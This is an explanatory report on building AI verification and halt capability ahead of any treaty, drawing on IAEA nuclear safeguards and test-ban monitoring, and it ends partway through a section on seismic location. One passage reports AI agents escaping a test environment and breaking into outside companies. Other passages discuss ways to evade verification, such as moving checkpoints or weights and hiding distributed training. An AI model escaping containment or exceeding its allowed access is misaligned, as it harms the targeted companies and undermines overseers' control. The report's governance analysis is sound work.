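# Building verification and halt capability for AI before a binding treaty

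## What verification and halt capability mean, and why build them early

Frontier developers are the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. No binding international treaty limits what they may train or how quickly. Such a treaty would be worth little if rivals could not check each other's compliance or if nobody could carry out a decision to stop. Some researchers want work on tools for both tasks to begin while governments are still far from agreeing on any limit, and more than a thousand employees of these companies joined them in July 2026.

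The checking problem resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Axios applied it to AI companies in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down together, but any company that slows alone risks defeat, so each carries on whatever it expects the others to do. Verification makes a conditional policy possible, "we slow for as long as you do", even though the temptation to carry on remains. That policy only makes sense for a party that would soon notice if the other sped up again. Anthropic wrote in its essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it would expect to slow or pause on roughly these terms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about states, which may refuse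 to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust others to do likewise.

### The terms

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps a rule or commitment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party "greater confidence" that another is following the rules. How much confidence is enough depends on how much harm a missed violation would do. Baker and colleagues divide verification into confirming that a party's declared computing is what the party claims and confirming that it has no undeclared large-scale computing. A verifier who checked only declared computing would catch careless violators but miss those determined enough to hide theirs.

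Monitoring is the continuous collection of data on which verification draws. A meter that records a data centre's electricity use is a monitoring device; an inspector who compares its readings with the owner's declared activities is verifying. (For nuclear material, the International Atomic Energy Agency calls its own system of accounting, seals, cameras and inspection "safeguards".)

A halt capability is a standing, tested ability to stop AI training, internal use or public service within a stated time. Halt latency is the time between the order and the stop. A cut-off mechanism is the device, software or procedure that carries out the halt. A company with a circuit breaker has a cut-off mechanism, but it does not yet have a halt capability if it has never settled who may trip the breaker or what else would lose power.

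Pacing is a looser term, and its advocates use it somewhat differently, so two people can both support pacing and disagree about whether development should ever stop. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, use the word to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction may build AIs above a chosen level of capability, and they count a temporary pause as one way of doing it. Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, only that companies take adequate time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it.

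A binding treaty is an agreement between states that creates obligations in international law. The one-page safety agreement that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is not one. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Not every AI treaty limits AI, either. The treaty that 29 countries signed in July 2026 was meant to establish an intergovernmental body (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026).

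### What exactly stops

An order to stop can refer to training, to internal use or to public service, and the year 2026 supplied an example of each.

Stopping a training run prevents a new or better model but leaves existing models working. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its own model training. Stopping internal use takes a model away from the developer's own staff and software, and it can apply to a model that has never been released. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it had also deactivated and encrypted an internal research prototype involved in the break-in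 and restricted researchers' access to it. Stopping public service cuts off customers. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered a suspension at Anthropic, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), and the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks.

A halt to public service alone leaves the developer free to use the model to build its successor. This is a significant loophole, because by Anthropic's count its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Under the simplest proposal from Lifland and colleagues, a government could instead require companies to spend all their computing on inference, the running of finished models, for outside users. This would stop training and internal use, and customers would notice very little.

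The stops of 2026 also involved little coordination. In each case one company stopped something of its own, either by choice or because its government told it to, and no rival abroad was waiting for proof. It is much harder for several developers in several countries to halt together and for each to show the others that it has really stopped.

### The parts of a training run

Monitoring and cut-off mechanisms have to attach to something physical or digital, so it helps to know what a frontier training run consists of.

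Verification begins with chips. Baker and colleagues describe large-scale use as thousands of specialised AI chips working for multiple months. A run's compute is the total calculation its chips perform, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A verifier who has counted the chips can easily set an upper limit on compute. Ten thousand chips running for 100 days supply 24 million chip-hours, so no activity, declared or secret, can have used more than that. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than rely on finding hidden data centres, partly because the supply chain for such chips is narrow.

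The data centre houses, cools and connects the chips. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging the results of their calculations, whereas chips that only generate text for users need to send far less data. Scher and Thiergart suggest that one could therefore group chips in sets of, say, 128, with fast links inside each set and very slow links out of it, so that the hardware could serve users but not take part efficiently in a large training run. Given access to the building, inspectors could also count chips and install cameras straight away. Distributed training makes verification harder because it spreads one run over many sites. Facilities with perhaps 5,000 chips each might together do the work of a single large one, so a verifier may have to watch fairly small facilities.

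Power supply is the least precise place to verify or halt AI work. A meter measures how much electricity the chips draw, which gives some check on whether declared work accounts for all of it. Power readings are a poor guide to what the work is, and Scher and Thiergart expect that it would be difficult to classify activity from them if a state wanted to disguise it. Cutting the power certainly stops a run, but it also stops everything else that depends on the same supply.

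The training run is a program that adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, distinguishes two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a large amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it learns, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. At intervals the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and anything else it needs to resume, so that a hardware fault does not waste weeks of work. Checkpoints make a halt less disruptive, because the developer loses only the work done since the last save. They also make it less effective, because the run can restart from the same point on the day the halt ends, or earlier at another site if someone has moved a copy there. An order to halt training is therefore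 incomplete unless it covers checkpoints.

Training produces a set of weights, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Copying the weights takes a tiny fraction of the effort of producing them. Once a copy has left the data centre, switching that data centre off no longer stops the model. Scher and Thiergart therefore treat protecting the weights from theft as part of verification, and suggest keeping them in a facility that inspectors can watch closely.

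Some important information about AI development is hard to detect from hardware. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research and development AI performs, how well the company oversees the actions of AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. A power meter cannot measure these things, so either others trust the company's figures or an outsider needs access to check them.

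### The case for starting early

The most straightforward reason to start early is that the technology will take years to develop. Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research and development before anyone could use them. One of the more promising devices is a tamper-resistant processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks or restricts what it does. They estimated that designing and testing it would take up to two years, and it would then still have to be fitted to existing chips. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic about the first steps. Commercial hardware can already run an agreed program on private data and reveal only the result, and he thinks this is good enough to begin with. He would not trust it to withstand a great power trying hard to break it, and he expects a more robust system to take a few years.

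Political opportunities may be brief. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that produced deep and relatively quick cooperation, sometimes between rivals. If an AI disaster or near miss had the same effect, governments would have to choose from the tools that already existed. If they had only a few months to negotiate, a device that needed two more years of engineering would be of little use.

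People can also support building the tools without supporting their use. A witness before Canadian parliamentarians conceded that the political will to stop frontier development was absent, but argued for building the capability anyway to have the option (testimony published on openparliament.ca). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does favour an eventual worldwide halt, calls the necessary infrastructure an Off Switch. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025), argues that even people who doubt the need for a halt should want an Off Switch.

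The lead-time argument has limits, though. Lifland and colleagues hold that the US government could require American companies to pace development today with essentially no further preparation, although preparing would make the effort cheaper and more effective. Baker and colleagues think that interviews and whistleblower programmes could provide some assurance at short notice, but that monitoring built into chips or attached to them can probably be circumvented until much more research is done. Early work therefore seems to matter most for agreements between rival states, because a government can send auditors into its own companies fairly quickly but has no such power over a rival's data centres.

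### Reasons for doubt

The capacity might never be needed. The Internet Governance Project, in *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), cites its own research disputing that self-improving AI systems will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful one. If that research is right, much of the expense would guard against a danger that never arrives. The danger could also arrive before the capacity is ready. Anthropic observes that verification for other technologies, such as the missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, took decades to build, in trust as well as equipment, and adds, "We don't have that long." That is a reason to hurry, but it also suggests that hurrying may not be enough.

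The risk of abuse is a more serious objection, partly because it weakens the claim that building these systems commits nobody to anything. That claim is fairly convincing for a cut-off mechanism, which does nothing until someone uses it, but less so for a monitoring system, which starts collecting information the day it is switched on. Baker and colleagues favour verification but warn that, without restraint, it could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power. They would require several parties to approve any enforcement carried out through the devices used for verification. The suspension at Anthropic suggests that a power to halt AI can cause trouble even in a country with established courts and a legislature. In their letter, the senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and argued that it gave buyers a reason to turn to Chinese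 models.

Verification can also give false comfort, because even perfect compliance with a rule can leave people in danger if the rule measures the wrong thing. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that finding technical rules that achieve their purpose remains an unsolved problem. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, is an example. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed it as one basis for common limits, but Kaplan notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a developer could in principle stay within a loss limit while its models became considerably better at writing code.

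### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of several competing developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, all at companies building frontier models, and by 2 August Willison (2026) cited 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

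The signatories argue that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may need "the option to buy time". Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and the technical and governance tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

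The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but would like to have the possibility later, with support from a third party. The statement also doesn't specify what would trigger a slowdown, what would end it or who would decide, all of which Anthropic had said in June that any credible pause must settle. The letter's significance is debatable. Agreement among the signatories matters because they know the technology from the inside and many of them compete fiercely with one another. But a slowdown that binds every competitor equally would also disadvantage their employers far less than slowing down alone, and Altman has said that OpenAI helped to shape the wording. By mid-September, China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's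 *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

As of early December 2026, no binding treaty limiting frontier AI is in force. The closest thing to a negotiation over shared limits is an exchange between companies. In November, Pachocki proposed that developers commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. On 4 December, Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own data and a counter-proposal. Any resulting commitment would be voluntary.

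## Nuclear safeguards before the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nuclear inspections also began without a general treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out its first inspection in 1962, eight years before the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and open their peaceful nuclear work to the agency. By the time the treaty took effect, the agency had inspection rules, trained staff and agreements with 32 states. This precedent is encouraging for people who want to build AI verification before a treaty, but how encouraging depends on why those states accepted inspections.

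### Inspection as a condition of supply

*Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007) traces the idea of safeguards to November 1945, when the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada offered to share basic atomic science once they could devise acceptable, reciprocal controls. Little came of the offer until December 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency. Under the policy that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied other countries with reactors and fuel through bilateral agreements. Those countries promised not to use them for military purposes and admitted American inspectors.

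These agreements became the model for the IAEA's own powers. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), the American delegation proposed very similar inspection provisions for the agency's founding Statute, and the other negotiators largely accepted them. (Fischer helped negotiate the Statute and worked at the agency until 1981.) American officials were unsure that safeguards would work, and some estimates of the number of inspectors needed for a single plant were extremely high. The officials went ahead partly because they expected less careful suppliers to replace the United States if it withdrew.

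The IAEA Statute entered into force in 1957 and required little of members beyond their share of the costs. A state had to accept safeguards only if it received nuclear help through the agency. The parties to a bilateral deal could also ask the agency to take over inspection from the supplier. Thailand, apparently at American prompting, proposed a clause that let any state request safeguards on its own activities. This clause later became a legal basis for inspection under the NPT, although some delegates had thought it naive because they believed no sensible government would request inspection of itself.

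For several years the IAEA had almost nothing to inspect. Eisenhower had planned four main tasks for it, but Fischer judges in *Looking back* that by 1957 none of them was likely to start soon. In June 1958 India, with Soviet support, asked the agency's Board of Governors not to set up a safeguards division yet, and lost by 17 votes to 6. The United States also weakened the agency that year by agreeing that Euratom, the atomic energy community of six West European states, could inspect its own members. The American governor on the Board had warned that after such a deal "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished".

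The IAEA inspectors' first job was to safeguard three tons of natural uranium that Canada supplied for a Japanese research reactor. The two governments asked for safeguards mainly to put the agency's unused provisions into practice. The Board argued for days before it approved a set of rules for this one case in January 1959. To avoid repeating that argument for every shipment, the Board began writing general rules.

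The IAEA's Board of Governors approved its first set of safeguards rules, *The Agency's Safeguards* (INFCIRC/26), on 31 January 1961. The rules covered only reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts, the material in them and small research facilities, and they bound a state only after it signed a specific agreement. States with very little material, such as 200 grams of plutonium or less, were exempt. Procedures for other kinds of plant were left until they were needed, and the Board planned to review the whole system after two years. It extended the rules to large reactors in 1964 and replaced them with a clearer set, INFCIRC/66, in 1965. Revisions added reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, in 1966, and fuel fabrication plants in 1968.

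The agency also needed practice. Its first inspection, in 1962, checked the design of a small research reactor in Norway. That year the United States invited the agency to try out its procedures on three American research reactors and a power reactor, and in 1964 it offered the Yankee power station in Massachusetts, a large commercial plant, for inspection. In 1967 ten inspectors followed ten tons of Yankee's used fuel through a reprocessing plant at West Valley, New York. Fischer reports that less than 0.3% of the material was unaccounted for. These inspections did not verify any limit on American bomb-making, because the United States was free to make bombs elsewhere. But the inspectors learned how to work in a large plant, and it became a little harder to complain that only weaker countries had to admit foreign inspectors.

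IAEA safeguards spread mainly because the United States used its position as a supplier. In the mid-1960s it decided to insist on them in new and amended nuclear agreements, except those with Euratom, and Britain did the same. Every American partner but Japan objected strenuously at first. They knew the American inspectors and got on with them, whereas the IAEA might send someone from a hostile country. They gave way because they still needed American fuel and equipment. By the middle of 1970 the agency had agreements covering 68 research reactors, 10 power reactors and four other plants.

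### What was ready by 1970

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. It leaves inspection procedures to separate agreements that each state without nuclear weapons must conclude with the IAEA. States that had already ratified had 180 days to start negotiating and another 18 months to finish. The drafters probably could not have set such short deadlines if they had first needed to create an inspectorate.

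The NPT's members could take over a working organisation, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It had inspectors, tested procedures for reactors and for some of the plants that process nuclear material, and a Board with authority to judge violations and report them to the United Nations Security Council. But the IAEA's existing rules applied to particular reactors or shipments, while the NPT covered all the peaceful nuclear material in a country, so members could not simply adopt them. The IAEA had foreseen part of this problem, and between 1967 and 1969 it had paid experts to work out how to follow material through a whole national industry.

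A committee open to every member of the agency began work on a model agreement in June 1970. The agency's staff had prepared a draft based on the INFCIRC/66 rules after a trial negotiation with Finland. Forty-eight states took part in the committee, which sent the Board a 116-paragraph text, known as INFCIRC/153, in March 1971. It remains the basis of comprehensive safeguards, which cover all of a country's peaceful nuclear material.

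The hardest arguments were about inspectors' powers. Japan wanted the agency only to check how states ran their own controls. The United States and the Soviet Union insisted that inspectors make independent measurements, and won. The Euratom states also got their way in limiting routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" within each plant, a restriction the agency later regretted.

Japan and Euratom's five members without nuclear weapons, which had some of the world's largest civil nuclear industries, refused to ratify the NPT until they knew exactly what safeguards they would have to accept. The Euratom agreement was signed in 1973 but took effect only in February 1977, and Japan's followed that December. After a decade of preparation, the IAEA still needed seven years from the treaty's entry into force to bring these industries under comprehensive safeguards.

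### How safeguards work

A state under comprehensive safeguards first declares all its nuclear material and describes the design of each plant. The agency and the operator divide the plant into material balance areas, zones small enough that the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves. The operator keeps accounts for each zone, and the state sends the agency regular reports of every change.

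Inspectors then compare the accounts with what is in the plant. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, and take samples for laboratory analysis. Once they have measured a container's contents, they can seal it, and they need not measure them again if the seal is intact on their next visit. Cameras record what happens in storage areas between visits. If the inspectors find a violation, they report it to the Director General, who must take it to the Board. The Board can order the state to comply, withdraw the agency's help, and refer the case to the Security Council, but it has no means of closing a plant by force.

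One of the two definitions that determine how intensive inspections must be is the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material from which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out. It is set at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These values are disputable. Fischer traces them to a United Nations study of the mid-1960s and notes that many believe competent states could now make a bomb with less. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces one estimate that a technically advanced state could build a 20-kiloton weapon with 3 kg of plutonium.

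The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a set time, called the timeliness goal, which reflects how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. A shorter goal requires more inspections. The standard goals are one month for separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials inside used fuel, and a year for material that would need further enrichment or irradiation.

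#### The material balance

The central calculation resembles a shop's stocktaking. At the end of each accounting period the operator works out the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the physical stock at the beginning, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the physical stock at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg, so it should have 90 kg left. If the operator measures 89 kg, the MUF is 1 kg. Someone may have stolen it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may have been slightly wrong. Even when no one has taken any material, the MUF is rarely zero, and measurement error makes it negative about half the time.

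In a large plant, ordinary measurement error can exceed the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its annual balance has a standard error (the typical spread of results caused by imperfect measurement alone) of 1% of that, or 80 kg. The inspector needs an alarm level high enough that honest plants seldom trigger it. If one false alarm in twenty years is tolerable, the level should be about 1.65 standard errors, or 132 kg.

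A loss of 132 kg would trigger that alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to understate the loss as to overstate it. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the loss must be another 1.65 standard errors larger, which brings it to 3.3 standard errors, or 264 kg (33 significant quantities). Detecting a loss of one significant quantity on the same terms would require a standard error of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the plant's annual throughput.

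The example assumes that errors follow a normal distribution with no bias, that the inspector knows their size, and that the operator strikes only one balance a year. With monthly balances, the plant handles about 667 kg per balance, so a 1% standard error is 6.7 kg and the reliably detectable loss falls to 22 kg, though that is still nearly three significant quantities. Monthly balances help less against slow theft, because a thief who took 5 kg a month would stay well below the 22 kg threshold and have 60 kg by the end of the year. If each month's error were independent, the errors would partly cancel over the year and the inspector could reliably detect a total loss of about 76 kg. But if a badly calibrated instrument made the same error every month, that figure would return to 264 kg.

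The calculation also assumes that the operator reports honestly. An operator who understates what came in, or overstates what went out or what remains, can steal plutonium and still report a MUF near zero, so inspectors insist on their own measurements. At the most sensitive plants, inspectors may be present continuously, and extra instruments inside the process can track plutonium without a shutdown to empty the equipment. Seals and cameras do not reduce the measurement error, but cameras may record a thief taking material out of the building even when the accounts do not reveal the loss. The 264 kg is therefore the smallest loss that annual accounting can detect by itself, and a state could not count on stealing that much unnoticed.

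### India and Iraq

The first major embarrassment for safeguards came on 18 May 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. It had little to do with accounting, because the plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that was not under IAEA safeguards. India had not joined the NPT. India's governor told the IAEA Board that the test broke no agreement and was part of a policy of using nuclear energy peacefully, but Canada maintained that India had breached the supply agreement.

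Inspectors had therefore missed nothing, because none had been sent, and the gaps were in the coverage and wording of safeguards agreements. Most older agreements prohibited "any military purpose", and a government could argue that an explosion for mining or moving earth had no military purpose. From 1975 the IAEA insisted that new agreements with states outside the NPT rule out nuclear explosives of any kind. The main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers' Group, whose 1977 guidelines asked members to require IAEA safeguards on exported technology and to export enrichment and reprocessing equipment sparingly. Coverage is still incomplete. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* lists India, Israel and Pakistan as the three states where safeguards applied only to specified items that year.

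Iraq was a worse failure, because it had joined the NPT and accepted comprehensive safeguards. Inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and checked two reactors and their fuel. The centre had more than 80 other structures, which inspectors had no right to enter on routine visits. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave IAEA teams unrestricted access to the country. They found three secret programmes to enrich uranium and work on a weapon design. By one estimate, the effort would have cost an industrialised country more than 10 billion dollars. Iraq had used none of its declared material in these programmes, so its declared accounts balanced.

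How close Iraq came to building a nuclear weapon is uncertain. The head of the UN commission on Iraq's weapons estimated in 1991 that Iraq might have had enough material for one device within 12 to 18 months. Weapon designers from four nuclear powers who studied captured documents in 1992 reportedly thought a crude weapon was at least three years away.

The agency also made the simpler mistake of setting the frequency of inspections by the amount of material in each plant rather than in the whole country. Iraq held more than 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, but it was split between two reactors, and neither had a significant quantity. During the Gulf crisis Iraq planned to seize both batches just after an inspection and make a single bomb from them. Fischer argues that if the agency had added up the material across the country, it would have inspected at least four times a year and could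 have discovered such a seizure within three months instead of six.

The agency already had the right to demand a "special inspection" anywhere in a country under comprehensive safeguards, but had never used it at an undeclared site. It tried to in North Korea in 1993, after laboratory analysis showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted and American satellite images showed two suspected waste stores. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. Special inspections are of limited value for routine checking if demanding one can set off a diplomatic crisis.

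The Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997, made wider access more routine. States that accept it give the agency more information about their nuclear industries and admit inspectors to any building on a nuclear site, as well as to factories that make parts for enrichment plants. The agency also began to take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work. Governments took six years and 55 drafting committee meetings to agree on the protocol, and signing remained voluntary. In figures from the early 2020s, Hiroshima for Peace counts 45 countries with comprehensive safeguards but no protocol in force. For these countries, the agency would conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use.

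Accounting for nuclear material at declared plants was still useful even though Iraq built secret ones. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues that thefts from declared plants still matter, partly because terrorists might use small amounts that a state with secret plants would not need. Iraq may also have chosen to build secret plants because it expected inspectors to notice a theft from the declared ones.

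### Whether early safeguards made the treaty possible

The crucial political change came in June 1963, when the Soviet Union, until then a persistent critic of safeguards, voted to extend them. Its governor told a surprised Board that his country had always considered them the agency's most important task. Fischer discusses several explanations, including improved relations with Washington after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the fact that Moscow had reason to regret helping China's bomb project. He thinks the underlying cause was fear of West Germany's growing nuclear industry.

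None of these reasons has much to do with how well safeguards were working. By mid-1963 the agency had been inspecting for about a year, mostly at small reactors, and this record is very unlikely to have changed Soviet minds. American partners accepted inspectors because they needed fuel, and the states that gave up nuclear weapons under the NPT were promised disarmament talks and access to civil technology in return. Superpower interest and supplier leverage therefore seem to explain most of the willingness to sign.

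Early safeguards helped settle one important dispute over the treaty. The first American draft, in 1965, would have accepted IAEA "or equivalent" safeguards, by which the Americans meant Euratom's. The Soviet Union objected that this would let a group of NATO members inspect themselves. IAEA safeguards were an alternative it could accept, since it sat on the agency's Board and had a say in its rules. The two sides agreed that every state without nuclear weapons would accept IAEA safeguards, and that the Euratom countries could negotiate theirs jointly. Without an existing agency, the two sides would have had to agree on an inspectorate as well as a treaty. They might still have managed it, but probably later.

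Early safeguards probably made the NPT quicker to conclude and much quicker to apply, once the powerful states wanted it for other reasons. Later scholarship complicates this account but does not overturn it. Elisabeth Roehrlich's *Inspectors for Peace* (2022) focuses on the dual task of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is to spread nuclear technology and deter weapons. A reviewer for the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024) calls the book the first comprehensive independent study of the agency and adds that the IAEA can neither stop nor punish offenders.

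Starting early also caused problems. Euratom had built its own inspectorate by 1958, so the IAEA later had to fit its work around a rival, and for years the two duplicated each other's inspections. They did not agree to share the work properly until 1992. The exports that gave the United States and Canada a reason to demand inspection also spread reactors and expertise, including the reactor that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test.

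### Fissile material and AI chips

The nuclear comparison appeals to AI researchers because both technologies depend on a scarce physical input. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, just as few countries could once supply enriched uranium. The chip tracking that Scher and Thiergart favour is close to how the IAEA treats a new member: an initial declaration, a check on it, then continuous accounts. (Chip registries would serve as the ledger.)

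Chips are easier to count than plutonium in a processing plant, where some of the material sticks to the pipes. An inspector who expects 100,000 chips should find 100,000, so counting them need not produce anything like the 264 kg uncertainty. Supplier leverage may also carry over to chips, since a country that sells them can make inspection a condition of sale.

But that leverage can fade, as it did in the nuclear case. Pakistan's Karachi power reactor originally ran on Canadian fuel, which came under safeguards before it left Canada, so the agency knew how much went in. Once Pakistan learned to make its own fuel, the agency no longer knew. In 1981 the Director General told the Board that he could no longer verify that nobody was diverting fuel there or at a similar plant in India. New measures fixed this within a year, but only after both governments came under pressure. A country that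 learns to make its own AI chips would likewise escape any system that depends on counting imports.

The biggest technical difference is that a chip can be used to break the rules without being moved. Inspectors who find plutonium still sealed in its container know it is not in a bomb, but a chip in its declared rack could be serving customers or training a forbidden model, and counting chips cannot show which. Scher and Thiergart therefore describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips did, verifiers check the records, and the owner shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. This is a material balance in chip-hours instead of kilograms, and it has the same measurement problem. If a country has a million AI chips and verifiers cannot explain 1% of their work over a year, the gap is equivalent to 10,000 chips running all year.

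A significant quantity of compute would also be harder to define. People disagree about whether a bomb needs 8 kg of plutonium or 3, but the physics does not change. The compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls as algorithms improve, so a limit that was safe when governments agreed on it could be too high a few years later. Distributed training could also lead verifiers to repeat the mistake made over Iraq's two reactors, so they would need to add up chips across a whole country, and perhaps across allied countries.

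Secret data centres may also be harder to find than secret nuclear sites. Reprocessing and enrichment leave chemical and isotopic traces that inspectors can collect. A hidden data centre gives off heat and draws power, but so do many other buildings. An AI verification system that lost track of the chips would therefore have few other ways to find them.

The analogy's most serious weakness is political. The NPT imposed inspection on states without nuclear weapons and exempted the five that had them, apart from civil plants they chose to offer. An agreement on frontier AI would be of little use unless it bound the United States and China, which lead the field. No supplier could have forced inspectors on the United States or the Soviet Union in the 1960s. The Soviet Union first offered to open some of its civil nuclear plants to the IAEA in 1982, twelve years after the treaty took effect.

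## Test-ban monitoring and other arms-control cases, including failures

The effort to ban nuclear tests is a closer precedent than the NPT for an AI agreement between the United States and China, because it required two rival superpowers to accept checks on each other. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in 1958 to discuss how to monitor a ban, but governments did not agree on the text of a treaty banning all tests until 1996.

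### The Geneva experts and the partial ban of 1963

Alarm about radioactive fallout created pressure for a test ban. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts how the Soviet Union and the United States at first disagreed about whether a commitment to stop testing or a system of controls should come first. The Soviet Union wanted the commitment first because it thought inspections without a treaty would help American spies. The United States wanted controls first because it feared that a closed society could test in secret. In 1957 the Soviet Union unexpectedly accepted that control posts could come before a treaty.

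The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, one Western team faced four delegations from the Soviet bloc. Explosions in the air or the ocean were easy to detect, but underground explosions were much harder, partly because the experts had data from only one, the American Rainier test of 1957, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT.) The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The experts settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which they expected to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. They did not decide who could order an inspection when the instruments could not tell an explosion from an earthquake.

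New American data soon undermined this agreement. Underground tests in October 1958 suggested that the network would reach 90% only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. The American scientist Albert Latter calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity might make its seismic signal 300 times weaker. The Soviet side was outraged and asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to get round it.

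Much of this pessimism was mistaken. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number of earthquakes in Romney's category was close to zero. But the negotiators of 1963 had only the earlier estimates, and they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The Soviet Union had offered two or three a year, and the United States wanted at least seven. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

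In 1959 a US panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended raising national funding for seismology from about $0.7 million a year to about $18 million, and Congress provided the money. By 1970 the United States had spent $202 million on seismology for test monitoring, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). Part of this went to a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismographs, whose earthquake records also helped geologists establish how the continents move.

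Richards and Zavales write that by the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. The research was thus about five years late. Even on time, it might not have secured a complete ban, since the Soviet Union disliked inspectors for reasons unrelated to seismology. Still, the leaders of all three negotiating powers apparently favoured a complete ban, and Richards and Zavales think the perceived weakness of monitoring did a great deal to prevent one. Early research can also reduce confidence, as it did here when the first results made a treaty look harder to verify than it was.

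### From a tremor to a location and a yield

The fastest seismic wave from an underground explosion is the P-wave, a pulse of compression that moves through the Earth much as sound moves through air. Seismologists locate the explosion by comparing the P-wave's arrival times at different stations. They have four unknowns (latitude, longitude, depth and the moment of the explosion), so they need at least four arrival times. They begin with a guess, calculate when the wave should have reached each station, and adjust the guess until the calculated times fit the recorded ones as closely as possible. Just below the Earth's crust a P-wave covers about 8 km a second, so a timing error of one second at a nearby station can move the estimated location by several kilometres.

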